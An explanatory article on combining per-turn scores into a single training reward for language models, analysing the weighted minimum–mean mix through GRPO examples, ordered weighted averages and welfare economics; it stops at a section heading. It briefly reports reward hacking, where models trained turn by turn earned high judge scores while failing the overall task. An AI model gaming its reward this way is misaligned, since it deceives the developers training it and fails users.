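# Combining Per-Turn Scores into One Reward with a Weighted Mix of the Minimum and the Mean

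## Why do several scores have to become one reward?

Reinforcement learning is one of the standard ways to train a language model. The model writes text, a scoring procedure gives it a number called the reward, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward text more likely. A developer can score each part of a long conversation or chain of reasoning separately, but the most common algorithms take only one number, so the scores have to be combined. A rule that turns the list of scores into a single number is called an aggregator. The two simplest are the average score and the lowest score.

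The scores within a conversation can differ widely. Suppose a model replies ten times to someone who is cooking dinner. Nine replies are good and score 1, and one is harmful and scores 0. The conversation is close to perfect if judged by its average score of 0.9, but it ranks with the worst possible conversations if judged by its minimum of 0. Someone has to decide which number training should raise.

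### Turns, steps and judges

A turn is one reply of the model in a conversation. A step is one unit of a written chain of reasoning, such as a line of algebra, or one action of an agent (a model that calls tools like a search engine and reads the results). A trajectory is the whole conversation, solution or episode, made of T turns or steps. A rollout is a trajectory sampled during training. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) is a survey of how training methods divide credit among a model's actions. It reports that agent trajectories run from 10 to more than 100 turns, and cites one software-engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64.

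The simplest option is an outcome reward, which checks only the final result and is typically 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. It is easy to compute when a program can check the answer, and it remains common for long tasks. In *Self-Credit* (2026), for example, the agents take a whole sequence of actions and then receive a single 0 or 1. The drawback, as *TRACE* (2026) describes it, is that this reward arrives only after the rollout is complete and does not identify which turns made the right answer more or less likely. Every step can be read, but in the analysis of *The Critical Horizon* (2026), the learner lacks a label for whether each step was valid. An outcome reward also doesn't suit conversations that have no final answer to check, such as a chat about dinner.

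Per-turn scores supply the missing labels and come from two kinds of scorer. A judge model is a general language model with instructions to grade. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated each exchange between a user and a mental-health chatbot against a written rubric. Developers train the other kind, a process reward model, specifically to score steps. In the usual design, described in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), it reads the problem and the solution so far and returns a number between 0 and 1 for the latest step.

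Training such a model takes a lot of labels. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues paid people to mark each line of machine-written solutions to mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral, which produced 800,000 labels across 75,000 solutions. Later projects automate this work, for instance with formal verification tools or a tree search that locates the first error. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), scores for intermediate steps give denser feedback than outcome rewards, but they are harder to collect and, if badly specified, easier to hack. A model hacks its reward when it learns to get high scores without doing the job well.

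Scoring each turn separately can miss harm that depends on earlier turns. *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of everyday conversations with images, describes a user who prepares raw chicken on a cutting board and later wants to make a cold tomato side on the same board, now empty, without confirming that anyone has washed it. "Go ahead" is harmless as a reply to that request alone but dangerous given what came before, so a judge has to read the earlier turns to notice the problem. The mental-health audit scored each exchange independently, and its authors acknowledge that such scores miss the way earlier context changes what a reply means. No aggregator can correct this, because if the harmful reply was wrongly scored 1, neither the minimum nor the mean will reflect the harm.

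Comparing two solutions requires combining each one's step scores into one number, even when the scores aren't used for training. Lightman and colleagues used their process reward model for best-of-N selection, which means sampling N solutions and keeping the one with the highest overall score, without changing the model that wrote them. They defined the overall score as the probability that every step is correct, and called this choice "an important but straightforward detail".

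### How a reward changes a model

Training uses the reward to update the model as well as to rank its responses. The model produces several responses to the same prompt, and the scorer gives each one a reward. The algorithm then changes the model's parameters to make the words of the better responses more probable and the words of the worse ones less probable. This update uses the rewards but no explanation of what was wrong with a response. The process repeats over many prompts.

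Calling a response "better" requires something to compare it with. PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older algorithm, compares the response's reward with a prediction from a second network, which must also be trained and is typically about the same size as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which needs fewer computing resources because it replaces that prediction with the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt. A response's reward minus the group average is its group-relative advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while other terms limit how much each update can change the model.

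In this example, four conversations start from the same opening and run for ten replies each. Conversation A is the cooking conversation from above.

| Conversation | Scores of the ten replies | Average | Advantage, if the average is the reward | Minimum | Advantage, if the minimum is the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | nine at 1, one at 0 | 0.9 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.4 |
| B | all at 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.1 | 0.8 | +0.4 |
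| C | all at 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| D | five at 0.8, five at 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The four averages have a mean of 0.7, so A gets 0.9 − 0.7 = +0.2. The four minimums have a mean of 0.4, so A gets 0 − 0.4 = −0.4. Training therefore reinforces A the most when the reward is the average and suppresses it the most when the reward is the minimum.

GRPO then applies a trajectory's advantage to every token in it (a token is a word or a piece of one). With the average as reward, the harmful reply in A gets the same +0.2 as the nine good ones, and this update makes it more likely. With the minimum as reward, the nine good replies get the same −0.4 as the harmful one. Zhang calls this uniform treatment a crude approximation that works for shorter trajectories but becomes less and less informative over long ones. The underlying problem is credit assignment, which means working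 out which action deserves the praise or blame. Aggregation doesn't solve this problem because it only sets how much praise or blame there is.

Two properties of the advantage matter whichever aggregator is used. First, it is entirely relative, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses, so adding 0.3 to all four rewards would leave every advantage the same. Second, if all the rewards in a group are identical, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. *VeriGate* (2026) gives this limitation as one reason to score steps as well as outcomes.

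The original GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels differences in scale between the minimum and the average. In the example, the minimums have a standard deviation of about 0.32, twice the averages' 0.16, but after division the largest advantage is about 1.26 in either case. Dr. GRPO, a variant, omits the division to reduce a bias related to how difficult each problem is. *Plan-R1* (2025) adds a safety reason for omitting it in motion planning, where collisions are rare and catastrophic. Groups that contain a violation have widely spread rewards, and dividing by that spread shrinks their advantages to the size of those in groups where little was at stake.

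### Three places where turn scores can enter

Merging the scores is a choice, and there are alternatives to it. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents*, distinguish three arrangements:

- a terminal reward, where only the final outcome counts and intermediate scores play no part;
- a delayed reward, where intermediate scores and outcome merge into one number that arrives at the end;
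- per-turn rewards, where each turn's score enters the calculation at that turn.

The minimum–mean mix is a rule for the delayed arrangement. It says how to compute the merged number.

In experiments by Wei and colleagues, per-turn rewards did better than either a merged reward or a terminal reward. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to send a query to a Wikipedia search engine and then answer a trivia question, which took two turns. With GRPO and a terminal reward, the trained model got none of the answers exactly right, down from 5% before training, so that run had collapsed. It got 33% with a merged reward and 50% with per-turn rewards. The gap was much narrower on a larger test with PPO, which covered seven question-answering datasets and up to four turns. There, per-turn rewards scored 44.7%, a terminal reward 43.2% and a merged reward 42.9%. The merged-reward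 figure comes from an earlier paper, not a new run, so the ordering of terminal and merged rewards in that test means little. The merged reward in their framework is also a discounted sum, not an average or a minimum.

Scores are merged largely to save compute. To compare turns fairly, the per-turn version of GRPO in Wei and colleagues samples a new group of replies at every turn, and each reply branches again at the next. With groups of size G and K turns, this takes G^(K−1) rollouts. For groups of eight and a ten-turn conversation, that is 8⁹, or about 134 million rollouts from one opening. The method also requires all rollouts in a group to have the same number of turns, but real conversations vary in length. *DeepSeekMath* has a variant that avoids the branching by normalising the step scores across the group and giving each token the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end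 after it. PPO can also take per-turn rewards without branching, but it needs the second network.

Another reason to keep a score for the whole trajectory is that training on turns separately can lower accuracy. When Wei and colleagues cut each rollout into single turns and trained on every turn as a separate example, average accuracy with per-turn rewards fell from 44.7% to 29.3%. Models trained this way often earned high intermediate rewards but low outcome rewards, which suggests that they had learned to earn high scores from the judge at each turn at the expense of the overall task.

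If scores are merged, the rule for merging them can affect training. In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to deal with simulated users in tasks such as booking travel. They separated two choices that usually go together: how to compute the trajectory's single score, which GRPO needs for its comparison within the group, and how to distribute reward among the turns. For their 8-billion-parameter model, replacing a plain sum of turn rewards with a sum that favours early progress raised the average result from 0.508 to 0.565. With that score fixed, three ways of distributing reward among turns gave results between 0.534 and 0.565. A 4-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. These differences are modest, and Qian and colleagues tested neither a minimum nor an average. Still, how the single score was computed, which Lightman and colleagues found straightforward for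 selecting solutions, affected training results more than how reward was distributed among turns.

### What the average hides and the minimum throws away

Averaging dilutes a single bad reply. One reply that drops from 1 to 0 lowers the average by 0.1 in a ten-turn conversation, but by only 0.02 in a fifty-turn one. Good replies can also make up for the loss, which is why A scores higher than B in the table although B contains no harmful reply. This is the wrong way to score some harms, because nine good cooking tips don't help a person who got food poisoning from the tenth. *SafeDialBench* (2025), a test of models under multi-turn attack, gives each dialogue its lowest turn score because one unsafe response is enough to cause harm. In Deng and colleagues' *DailySafe*, a conversation counts as safe only if the model deals with the relevant risk and no turn gives unsafe guidance.

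The average is still a reasonable measure. In the mental-health audit, average turn scores closely tracked the scores given to whole conversations. If most conversations are fairly even in quality, the average describes them well. But it can fit closely across many conversations and still miss the rare one in which a single reply goes badly wrong, where the minimum and the average give very different scores.

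The minimum has the opposite problem because it ignores every turn except the worst. A conversation with one reply at 0 and nine at 1 gets the same reward as one with ten replies at 0, so once one reply scores 0, the other nine can't change the reward. Nine excellent replies and one clumsy one at 0.5 also get a lower reward than ten mediocre replies at 0.6. If every conversation in a group contains a reply at 0, all the minimums are equal and all the advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing from the group, however much the other replies differ.

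Taking the minimum also requires scores that rate the quality of each reply, so that a low score means a bad reply. In the environments of Qian and colleagues, a turn's reward measures progress instead, so a clarifying question earns 0 even when it leads directly to the right answer. Taking the minimum there would punish useful behaviour.

In the cooking conversation, then, a developer would not want to raise only the minimum or only the average. *SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trained models on hostile multi-turn conversations, put both into the reward. The minimum is there so that good turns cannot cancel out a bad one, and the average is there so that the rest of the dialogue still counts.

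## How does the weighted mix of minimum and mean work?

Hu and colleagues take a weighted average of the two numbers. Call the lowest score in a conversation m and the average score r̄ (pronounced "r-bar"). The trajectory reward is then

R = λm + (1−λ)r̄

where λ, the worst-turn weight, is a number from 0 to 1 that the developer sets. At λ = 0 the minimum drops out and R is the ordinary average. At λ = 1 the average drops out and only the worst turn counts.

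Rearranging the terms gives an equal form that is easier to interpret:

R = r̄ − λ(r̄ − m)

The reward is the average score minus a fraction λ of the gap between the average and the lowest score. If all turns have the same score, or there is only one turn, the gap is zero and λ has no effect. The deduction depends on how uneven the scores are. For five turns at 0.2, the deduction is zero because the average is also 0.2. Four turns at 1 and one at 0.2 average 0.84, so the deduction is 0.64λ.

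### When the preference switches

Two five-turn conversations, different from the A and B in the earlier table, show how λ affects the reward. Conversation A scores 0.7 on every turn. Conversation B scores 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.2. A's mean and minimum are both 0.7, so its reward is 0.7 at every λ. B has a mean of 0.84 and a minimum of 0.2, so its reward is 0.84 − 0.64λ.

| λ | Reward of A | Reward of B | Higher reward |
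|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.84 | B |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.78 | B |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.71 | B |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.68 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.52 | A |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | A |

The two rewards are equal when 0.84 − 0.64λ = 0.7, which gives λ ≈ 0.22. B ranks higher when λ is smaller than this, and A ranks higher when it is larger.

The same calculation works for any pair in which one conversation has the higher average and the other has the higher minimum. Let D be the difference between the averages and d the difference between the minimums, both as positive numbers. The conversation with the higher average leads by (1−λ)D − λd. This lead shrinks to zero at

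λ = D / (D + d)

For A and B, D is 0.14 and d is 0.5, so the switching point is 0.14/0.64, or about 0.22 again. The choice of λ changes which conversation ranks first only when one has the higher average and the other has the higher minimum.

The switching point can be low. The cooking conversation from the previous section (average 0.9, minimum 0) scores lower than a conversation with ten replies at 0.8 once λ exceeds 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11.

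Adding perfect turns to B raises the switching point, but only up to a limit. With 49 perfect turns and one at 0.2, B's average is 0.984 and the switching point is 0.36. As the number of perfect turns grows, D approaches 0.3 while d stays at 0.5, so the switching point approaches 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. If λ is at least 0.375, A ranks higher no matter how many perfect turns B contains.

The switching point depends on how the judge spaces its scores. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't move it, because D and d both grow tenfold. But suppose a harsher judge squares every score, which keeps the replies in the same order. A then scores 0.49 on every turn, B scores 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.04, and the switching point moves from 0.22 to 0.41. So a value of λ that works well with one judge may rank the same conversations differently with another, even if the two judges agree about which replies are better.

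### How much more does the worst turn count?

The formula is also a weighted sum of the individual scores. The average part gives every turn a weight of (1−λ)/T. The minimum part gives an extra λ to the lowest-scoring turn and nothing to the others. Sorting the scores therefore gives these weights:

- the lowest score has weight λ + (1−λ)/T;
- each other score has weight (1−λ)/T.

Together the weights add up to 1. Dividing the first by the second shows how many times more the worst turn counts than any other turn:

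ratio = 1 + λT/(1−λ)

At λ = 0.5, the worst turn in the five-turn conversation B has weight 0.6 and each of the others has 0.1, a ratio of 6. With the same λ and T = 6, the ratio is 7.

With the same λ, the ratio of the worst turn's weight to each other turn's weight is higher in longer conversations. At λ = 0.5 it equals T + 1, which is 11 for ten turns and 51 for fifty. The ratio rises because more turns share the half of the total weight that comes from the mean, so the weight of each other turn falls from 0.1 in a five-turn conversation to 0.01 in a fifty-turn one. The worst turn's weight falls only slightly, from 0.6 to 0.51.

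This matters when conversations in the training data differ in length. Hu and colleagues trained on dialogues of one to ten turns, with an average of 7.28 in the set they used for reinforcement learning. Their table of training settings doesn't give a value for λ. If λ was 0.5, the worst turn counted three times as much as the other turn in a two-turn dialogue, and eleven times as much as each of the other turns in a ten-turn dialogue.

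Only the lowest-scoring turn gets extra weight, even when several turns are bad. With λ = 0.5 again, five perfect turns give a reward of 1. If one turn drops to 0.2, the reward falls by 0.48, to 0.52. If a second turn also drops to 0.2, the reward falls by only another 0.08, to 0.44. The first bad turn lowers the reward six times as much as the second, although the two replies may be equally harmful. The mix therefore clearly separates conversations with no bad turns from those with one, but is much less sensitive to a second bad turn.

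### The mix as an ordered weighted average

The weighted mix of minimum and mean is a type of ordered weighted average, or OWA. An OWA sorts the scores from highest to lowest, multiplies each by the weight of its position, and adds the results. The weights are never negative and sum to 1. Emrouznejad and Marra (2014), in *Ordered Weighted Averaging Operators 1988–2014*, trace this family of rules to a 1988 paper by Ronald Yager on merging several criteria into one overall decision. They stress that each weight belongs to a position in the order, not to a particular item. The mix therefore gives the largest weight to whichever turn in a conversation scores worst, and the developer doesn't need to know in advance which turn that will be.

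For five turns with scores sorted from highest to lowest, the mean has the weights (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and the minimum has (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The mix at λ = 0.5 is halfway between them, at (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.6). Merigó (2012), in *OWA operators in the weighted average and their application in decision making*, lists this blend of minimum and average as the "and-like S-OWA operator" and credits it to a 1993 paper by Yager. The name refers to the logical "and", because a statement of the form "this and that" is only as true as its least true part. An earlier conference paper by Merigó (2009) gives a more general version that can also put extra weight on the highest score. When that extra weight is zero, the result is exactly the weights above.

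In this literature, a rule's orness measures how optimistic it is. Each position in the ranking has a value, falling in equal steps from 1 for the highest score to 0 for the lowest, and orness is the average of these values under the rule's weights. The maximum has an orness of 1, the mean 0.5 and the minimum 0. The mix puts an extra weight of λ on the lowest score, whose position has value 0, and spreads the remaining 1−λ evenly over all positions, whose values average 0.5. Its orness is therefore (1−λ)/2, or 0.25 at λ = 0.5. With a constant λ, the overall degree of pessimism is the same for conversations of any length, but the ratio of the worst turn's weight to each other turn's weight changes with length.

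The mix is only one way to get from the mean to the minimum. *A family of OWA operators based on Faulhaber's formulas* (2018) gives conditions for another family with the same two endpoints. *Fuzzy granular approximation classifier* (2022), which describes OWA as a "softer" version of the minimum, includes a set of weights that rise in equal steps towards the worst score. For five turns, these are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. They have the same orness (1/3) as the mix at λ = 1/3, but they spread the extra weight over several bad turns. Conversation B gets 0.73 with the stepped weights and 0.63 with the mix. If a second turn of B also drops to 0.2, both rules give 0.52, so the mix takes off more than the stepped weights for the first bad turn and less for the second.

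### What always holds

Four properties hold for every value of λ from 0 to 1, and each has a short proof.

- Improving a turn never lowers the reward (the rule is monotone). A higher score on one turn can't reduce the minimum, and it raises the average by 1/T of the improvement. If λ is below 1, the reward always goes up.
- The order of the turns makes no difference. Shuffling a list of numbers changes neither its lowest value nor its average.
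- The reward is never below the minimum or above the mean. The minimum can't exceed the mean, and a weighted average of two numbers lies between them. *The Joint Weighted Average (JWA) Operator* (2023) lists this property as "internal boundedness" for rules that combine two kinds of average.
- The rule is concave, which means that blending two conversations turn by turn gives a reward at least as high as the average of their two rewards. The mean of the blend is exactly the average of the two means, and no turn in the blend can score below the average of the two minimums.

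Averaging B with a reversed copy of itself, which scores 0.2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, illustrates the reward's concavity. At λ = 0.5, B and the copy each have a reward of 0.52. Their turn-by-turn average, 0.6, 1, 1, 1 and 0.6, has the same mean but a reward of 0.72. Two moderate lapses lower the reward less than one severe lapse with the same total loss.

*RIGA* (2023), a paper on interactive optimisation, notes that researchers in social choice often favour balanced outcomes in a similar way, using an OWA with the largest weights on the worst-off. It connects such weights to the Pigou–Dalton transfer, which moves some benefit from a better-off person to a worse-off one without changing the total. The equivalent in B would be to move 0.1 from a perfect turn to the turn at 0.2. The mean would stay at 0.84, the minimum would rise to 0.3 and the reward would increase by 0.1λ. The mix favours evenness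 only when it raises the lowest score, so a transfer between two turns that both stay above the minimum has no effect, because their weights are equal.

Ignoring the order of turns also has a drawback. A harmful reply in the second turn may mislead the user for the rest of the conversation, while the same reply at the end may be easy to correct. If the judge gives it the same score in both places and the other scores are unchanged, the reward is the same.

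### The lowest average an opponent can produce

The mix can also be seen as a worst-case weighted average. The ordinary average gives each turn weight 1/T. If an opponent removes a fraction λ of each turn's weight and reassigns it to any turns they choose, the lowest weighted average they can produce is R.

The result has two parts. The weight that stays in place contributes (1−λ)r̄, whatever the opponent does. The moved weight contributes λ times a weighted average of the scores, which cannot be lower than the lowest score, m. The opponent reaches that limit by putting all of the moved weight on the worst turn, which contributes λm and makes the total λm + (1−λ)r̄.

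In conversation B at λ = 0.5, each turn starts with a weight of 0.2. The opponent takes 0.1 from each turn and puts the collected 0.5 on the last one, which raises that turn's weight to 0.6. The weighted average is then 4 × 0.1 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52, which matches the formula.

The opponent must take the same fraction from every turn for the result to match the mix. If the opponent could take all 0.5 from the perfect turns, the last turn would have a weight of 0.7 and the average would fall to 0.44, which is stricter than the mix.

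In probability theory, this construction is called a linear-vacuous mixture. The "linear" part is an ordinary expected value, and the "vacuous" part represents complete ignorance about which outcome will occur, so its lower limit is the worst outcome. *Linear Vacuous Mixtures*, a page of software documentation, gives an example with four outcomes worth 5, 5, −5 and −5. The first two have a combined probability of 0.5, so the expected value is 0. If 10% of the probability can move to any outcome, the lowest possible expected value is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5. The mix of minimum and mean is the special case in which all turns start with equal probability.

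*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* applies a related idea to machine learning when a small fraction of the data may be arbitrarily wrong. Its method minimises losses, so the worst case is the highest loss and the objective combines a mean with a maximum. According to the paper, the worst case can be infinite unless there is a limit on how large a loss can be. Per-turn scores between 0 and 1 already have such a limit, so the opponent can reduce the reward by at most λ.

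### Good turns can still pay for a bad one

For any λ below 1, improvements on other turns can offset a loss on the worst turn. The ratio from earlier gives the total improvement needed to offset a one-point loss. For five turns, it is 2.25 at λ = 0.2, 6 at λ = 0.5 and 46 at λ = 0.9.

Take conversation A at λ = 0.5 and lower one of its turns from 0.7 to 0.65. The loss of 0.05 requires a total gain of 0.3 on the other four turns, or 0.075 each. The new scores are 0.775 four times and 0.65 once, and the reward is still 0.7. (For an improvement to the worst turn, the rate holds only until that turn catches up with the next-lowest one. After that, a different turn carries the extra weight.)

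Scores can't go above 1, which limits how much the other turns can compensate for a low one. In A, the other four turns can gain at most 0.3 each, or 1.2 in total. At an exchange rate of 6, this offsets a loss of 0.2 in the fifth turn. Four perfect turns and one at 0.5 therefore tie with A, but B's 0.2 is too low for its perfect turns to offset. At smaller values of λ, perfect turns can offset much more. Below λ = 0.125, four perfect turns and one at 0 get a higher reward than A.

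A higher exchange rate doesn't always protect better against a bad turn, because a longer conversation also has more turns that can improve. At λ = 0.5 and fifty turns, the rate is 51, so it is harder for any single turn to compensate for a bad one, but 49 turns can contribute. If all 49 are perfect, the worst turn can fall to about 0.41 and the conversation will still tie with one that scores 0.7 on all fifty turns. In the five-turn case, the worst turn could only fall to 0.5.

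A high reward still limits how bad the worst turn can be. If the lowest score has weight w, the other turns can contribute at most 1−w to the reward R, so the lowest score must be at least 1 − (1−R)/w. At λ = 0.5, a five-turn conversation with a reward of 0.9 can't contain a turn below 0.83. If the reward were the plain average, the limit would be 0.5. With fifty turns, the mix still rules out any turn below 0.80, while an average of 0.9 allows several turns at 0.

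The limit disappears when rewards are low, which matters because training compares poor trajectories too. At λ = 0.5, a conversation with four perfect turns and one at 0 gets a reward of 0.4. Five mediocre turns at 0.39 get 0.39, so the conversation with the worst possible reply ranks higher. Increasing λ to 0.9 makes this reversal rarer but doesn't eliminate it, because the first conversation then gets 0.08, which is still more than five turns at 0.07.

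In Hu and colleagues' setup, a high mark can also make up for a low one within a single turn. Their judge marks each reply separately for safety, usefulness and faithfulness, and the turn's score is a weighted sum of the three. A useful but less safe reply may therefore not have the lowest score in its conversation, and the extra weight λ then falls on another turn. They used a stricter rule in the earlier stage, when the model learned from example dialogues, and discarded any dialogue whose lowest safety mark fell below a threshold. The mix has no such threshold, so enough good turns may make up for the reward lost to an unsafe one.

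## What could justify counting both the worst case and the average?

Statisticians and economists combined worst cases with averages long before anyone trained a language model. They arrived at the same formula for different reasons, and λ has a different meaning in each field, but only some of those meanings make sense for a conversation.

### Probabilities that deserve only partial trust

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the maximin rule between 1939 and 1950 for decisions whose results depend on something unknown. The decision maker finds the worst possible result of each option and chooses the option whose worst result is best, without using probabilities.

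Suppose a farmer has to choose a crop before knowing whether there will be a drought, and past experience suggests a 10% chance of one. The harvest figures below are invented.

| Crop | Harvest in a normal year | Harvest in a drought | Expected harvest | Worst harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Sorghum | 8 | 4 | 7.6 | 4 |
| Millet | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Maximin selects millet, and would do so even if droughts came once in a thousand years. Expected value selects maize, which is a bad choice if the 10% estimate is far too low.

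Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, proposed a compromise for someone who has a guess about the probabilities but doesn't fully trust it. The farmer first finds the best worst case available, which is millet's 6, and decides how much of it to give up, say 2. This rules out any crop whose worst harvest is below 4. Among the remaining crops, the farmer picks the one with the highest expected harvest, which is sorghum. (Hodges and Lehmann worked with losses, so they limited the largest loss instead of the smallest gain.)

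This procedure sets a floor, but decision theorists also use a weighted version, (1−λ) × expected value + λ × worst case. Maize then scores 9 − 9λ, sorghum 7.6 − 3.6λ and millet 6. Maize scores highest up to λ ≈ 0.26, sorghum from there to about 0.44, and millet above that.

Any option that wins under the weighted version (for λ below 1) also wins under a floor set at its own worst case, because an option that beat it there would have a higher weighted score too. But an option that wins under a floor may not win under any λ. If sorghum yielded only 7 in a normal year, its expected harvest would be 6.7 and a floor of 4 would still select it. No value of λ would, since maize wins when λ is below 1/3 and millet wins when it is above. A developer who wants to guarantee a minimum standard therefore can't always get the same result by adjusting λ.

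The epsilon-contamination model from robust statistics gives a reason for the weighted version. It is the same as the linear-vacuous mixture from the previous section, where ε is the fraction of belief that could follow any probabilities. With ε = 0.2, the chance of drought could be anything from 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% to 8% + 20% = 28%. A cautious farmer judges each crop by the least favourable chance in that range. For maize this is 28%, which gives an expected harvest of 7.2. The weighted formula gives the same number, 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 0 = 7.2. If the outcomes are equally likely turns and λ replaces ε, the formula becomes the minimum–mean mix.

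A similar rule by the economist Leonid Hurwicz combines the worst result with the best one instead of the average. It doesn't use probabilities, so the farmer would rank the crops the same way whether droughts came every other year or once a century. Applied to conversations, it would use only the highest and lowest scores. With equal weights, the scores 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.2 and the scores 1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 both get 0.6. The minimum–mean mix at λ = 0.5 gives them 0.52 and 0.28.

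### Priority for the worst-off

In *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne describe two extremes among the ways welfare economists rank distributions of wellbeing. Utilitarianism ranks them by total or average benefit and gives the worst-off no priority. Leximin compares the worst-off first and moves up to the next person only to break a tie. This gives the worst-off absolute priority, so a tiny gain for them can outweigh large gains for everyone else. A weighted mix of average and minimum wellbeing gives them some priority, but not absolute priority.

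Bossert and Kamaga (2018), in *An axiomatization of the mixed utilitarian–maximin social welfare orderings*, proved which principles lead to this mix. Four of them together imply that only the average and the minimum can affect the ranking:

- If two distributions are sorted from lowest to highest and one has more at every position, it is better (the weak Suppes–Sen principle).
- A Pigou–Dalton transfer, described in the previous section, never makes things worse as long as the two people keep their order.
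- Small changes in wellbeing don't cause abrupt reversals in the ranking (continuity).
- Taking from someone in the middle to benefit both the worst-off person and someone better off than the donor is an improvement, as long as everyone keeps their place in the order (the composite transfer principle).

A fifth principle, cardinal full comparability, then narrows the choice to a weighted sum of the two numbers.

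The composite transfer principle is the hardest to accept. Five turns might score 0.2, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. If the second-worst score falls by 0.11, the worst rises by 0.01 and the best rises by 0.10, the scores become 0.21, 0.49, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9. The average is still 0.6 and the minimum is slightly higher, so the mix rises for any λ above 0, even though nearly all of what the second-worst turn lost went to the best one. With the stepped weights from the previous section, which also favour low scores but not only the lowest, the same change would lower the reward.

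Bossert, D'Ambrosio and Kamaga (2020), in *Extreme values, means, and inequality measurement*, used a version of this principle to characterise the gap between average and minimum income as a measure of inequality. The mix deducts the same gap from the average. They describe their other axioms for this measure as well established, but concede that some axioms in the paper may seem "somewhat controversial". They also note that the axioms inevitably reflect the measures they were chosen to describe. The proof therefore shows what someone who adopts the mix has to accept, but gives no independent reason to adopt it.

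In income data from 36 countries, this gap between the average and the minimum closely tracked most standard measures of absolute inequality. This result is weak evidence for using the gap on conversations. Every income below 1% of the national average had been raised to that level, so in many countries the gap was probably almost equal to the average.

In work on prioritarian welfare functions, Lumer objects that leximin is "hardhearted" towards everyone except the worst-off, even the second worst-off. The mix is less severe because everyone still counts in the average, but it gives the second worst-off no more weight than the best-off. Lumer prefers prioritarianism, in which the weight of a benefit decreases gradually as its recipient becomes better off.

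Cardinal full comparability requires that the ranking stay the same if every score is multiplied by the same positive number or raised by the same amount. The judge must also use the same scale for every turn, so that 0.2 means the same in turn three as in turn eight, and a difference of 0.1 means the same anywhere on the scale. A judge that marks greetings leniently and medical advice harshly would break this condition.

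A developer could reasonably reject part of this requirement. The axioms support the weighted sum only if the judge's zero has no special meaning. If a score of 0 means a complete failure, there is less reason to insist that adding a constant to every score should leave the ranking unchanged. The developer could then use other combinations of minimum and average, such as m^λ × r̄^(1−λ). Doubling all scores doesn't change the ranking under this rule, but adding 0.1 to all of them can. With λ between 0 and 1, the rule also gives a reward of 0 to any conversation that contains a turn scored 0, so good turns can't compensate for a complete failure.

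Schneider and Kim (2020), in *The utilitarian–maximin social welfare function and anomalies in social choice*, derive the mix of minimum and mean from a simpler set of axioms and find that it explains some of people's choices that standard theory doesn't, including the social Allais paradox. Their work concerns how people choose between distributions for a society, so it is only indirect evidence about how they would judge a conversation.

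### In a conversation, every turn happens

The farmer will have either a normal year or a drought, and λ reflects doubt about which is more likely. In a ten-turn conversation, however, the user receives all ten replies. The weight of 1/10 on each turn is that turn's share of the conversation, not the probability that it will occur. Because there is no probability estimate to distrust, the argument from Hodges and Lehmann doesn't directly apply.

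It does apply in one narrow case, where a user will act on only one of ten replies and the developer doesn't know which. A reasonable first guess is that each reply has a 1/10 chance of being the one. The developer can then use λ to account for doubt about that guess, for instance because users may be more likely to act on the dangerous advice.

Welfare economics is a closer match because everyone in the distribution actually exists. *A Mixed Bentham-Rawls Criterion for Intergenerational Equity* (Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long, 2007) applies the mix to a sequence in time. It ranks paths of economic development by a weighted sum of the total wellbeing of all generations, with later ones discounted, and the wellbeing of the worst-off generation.

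Mixing the two terms is meant to avoid the extremes of each. The discounted total gives almost no weight to people in the distant future and can require large sacrifices from early, poor generations. Maximizing the minimum alone, a rule called maximin, can keep a poor society poor. If the first generation is the poorest, any saving makes it poorer, so the rule forbids saving even when later generations would gain enormously. For this reason the philosopher John Rawls, whose name economists often attach to maximin, rejected applying it unmodified between generations.

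Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long simulated a society that lives off a depleted natural resource, such as a fishery, using a mix that weights the discounted total and the minimum equally. Under the discounted total alone, the first generation could consume 43% of the level that society would eventually reach. Under the minimum alone, it could consume just under 60%, but consumption then stayed there forever. Under the mix, consumption started close to 50% and began to grow after about 18 generations. *The Mixed Bentham-Rawls Intertemporal Choice Criterion and Rawls’ Just Savings Principle* later proved that the gap between the richest and poorest generations is smaller under the mix than under the discounted total.

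But the moral argument for this mix doesn't fit most conversations. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long treat a family line as both "one" and "many". It is one because it can trade wellbeing at one time for wellbeing at another, as a single person does, and many because it includes individuals with their own claims. A poor great-grandmother gains nothing from her descendants' wealth. A conversation usually has a single user, who receives all the replies, good and bad. The turns have no claims of their own, so fairness isn't a reason to give the worst one extra weight. It could be a reason if the turns affected different people, as when an agent answers emails from ten customers.

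### When one fault spoils the whole

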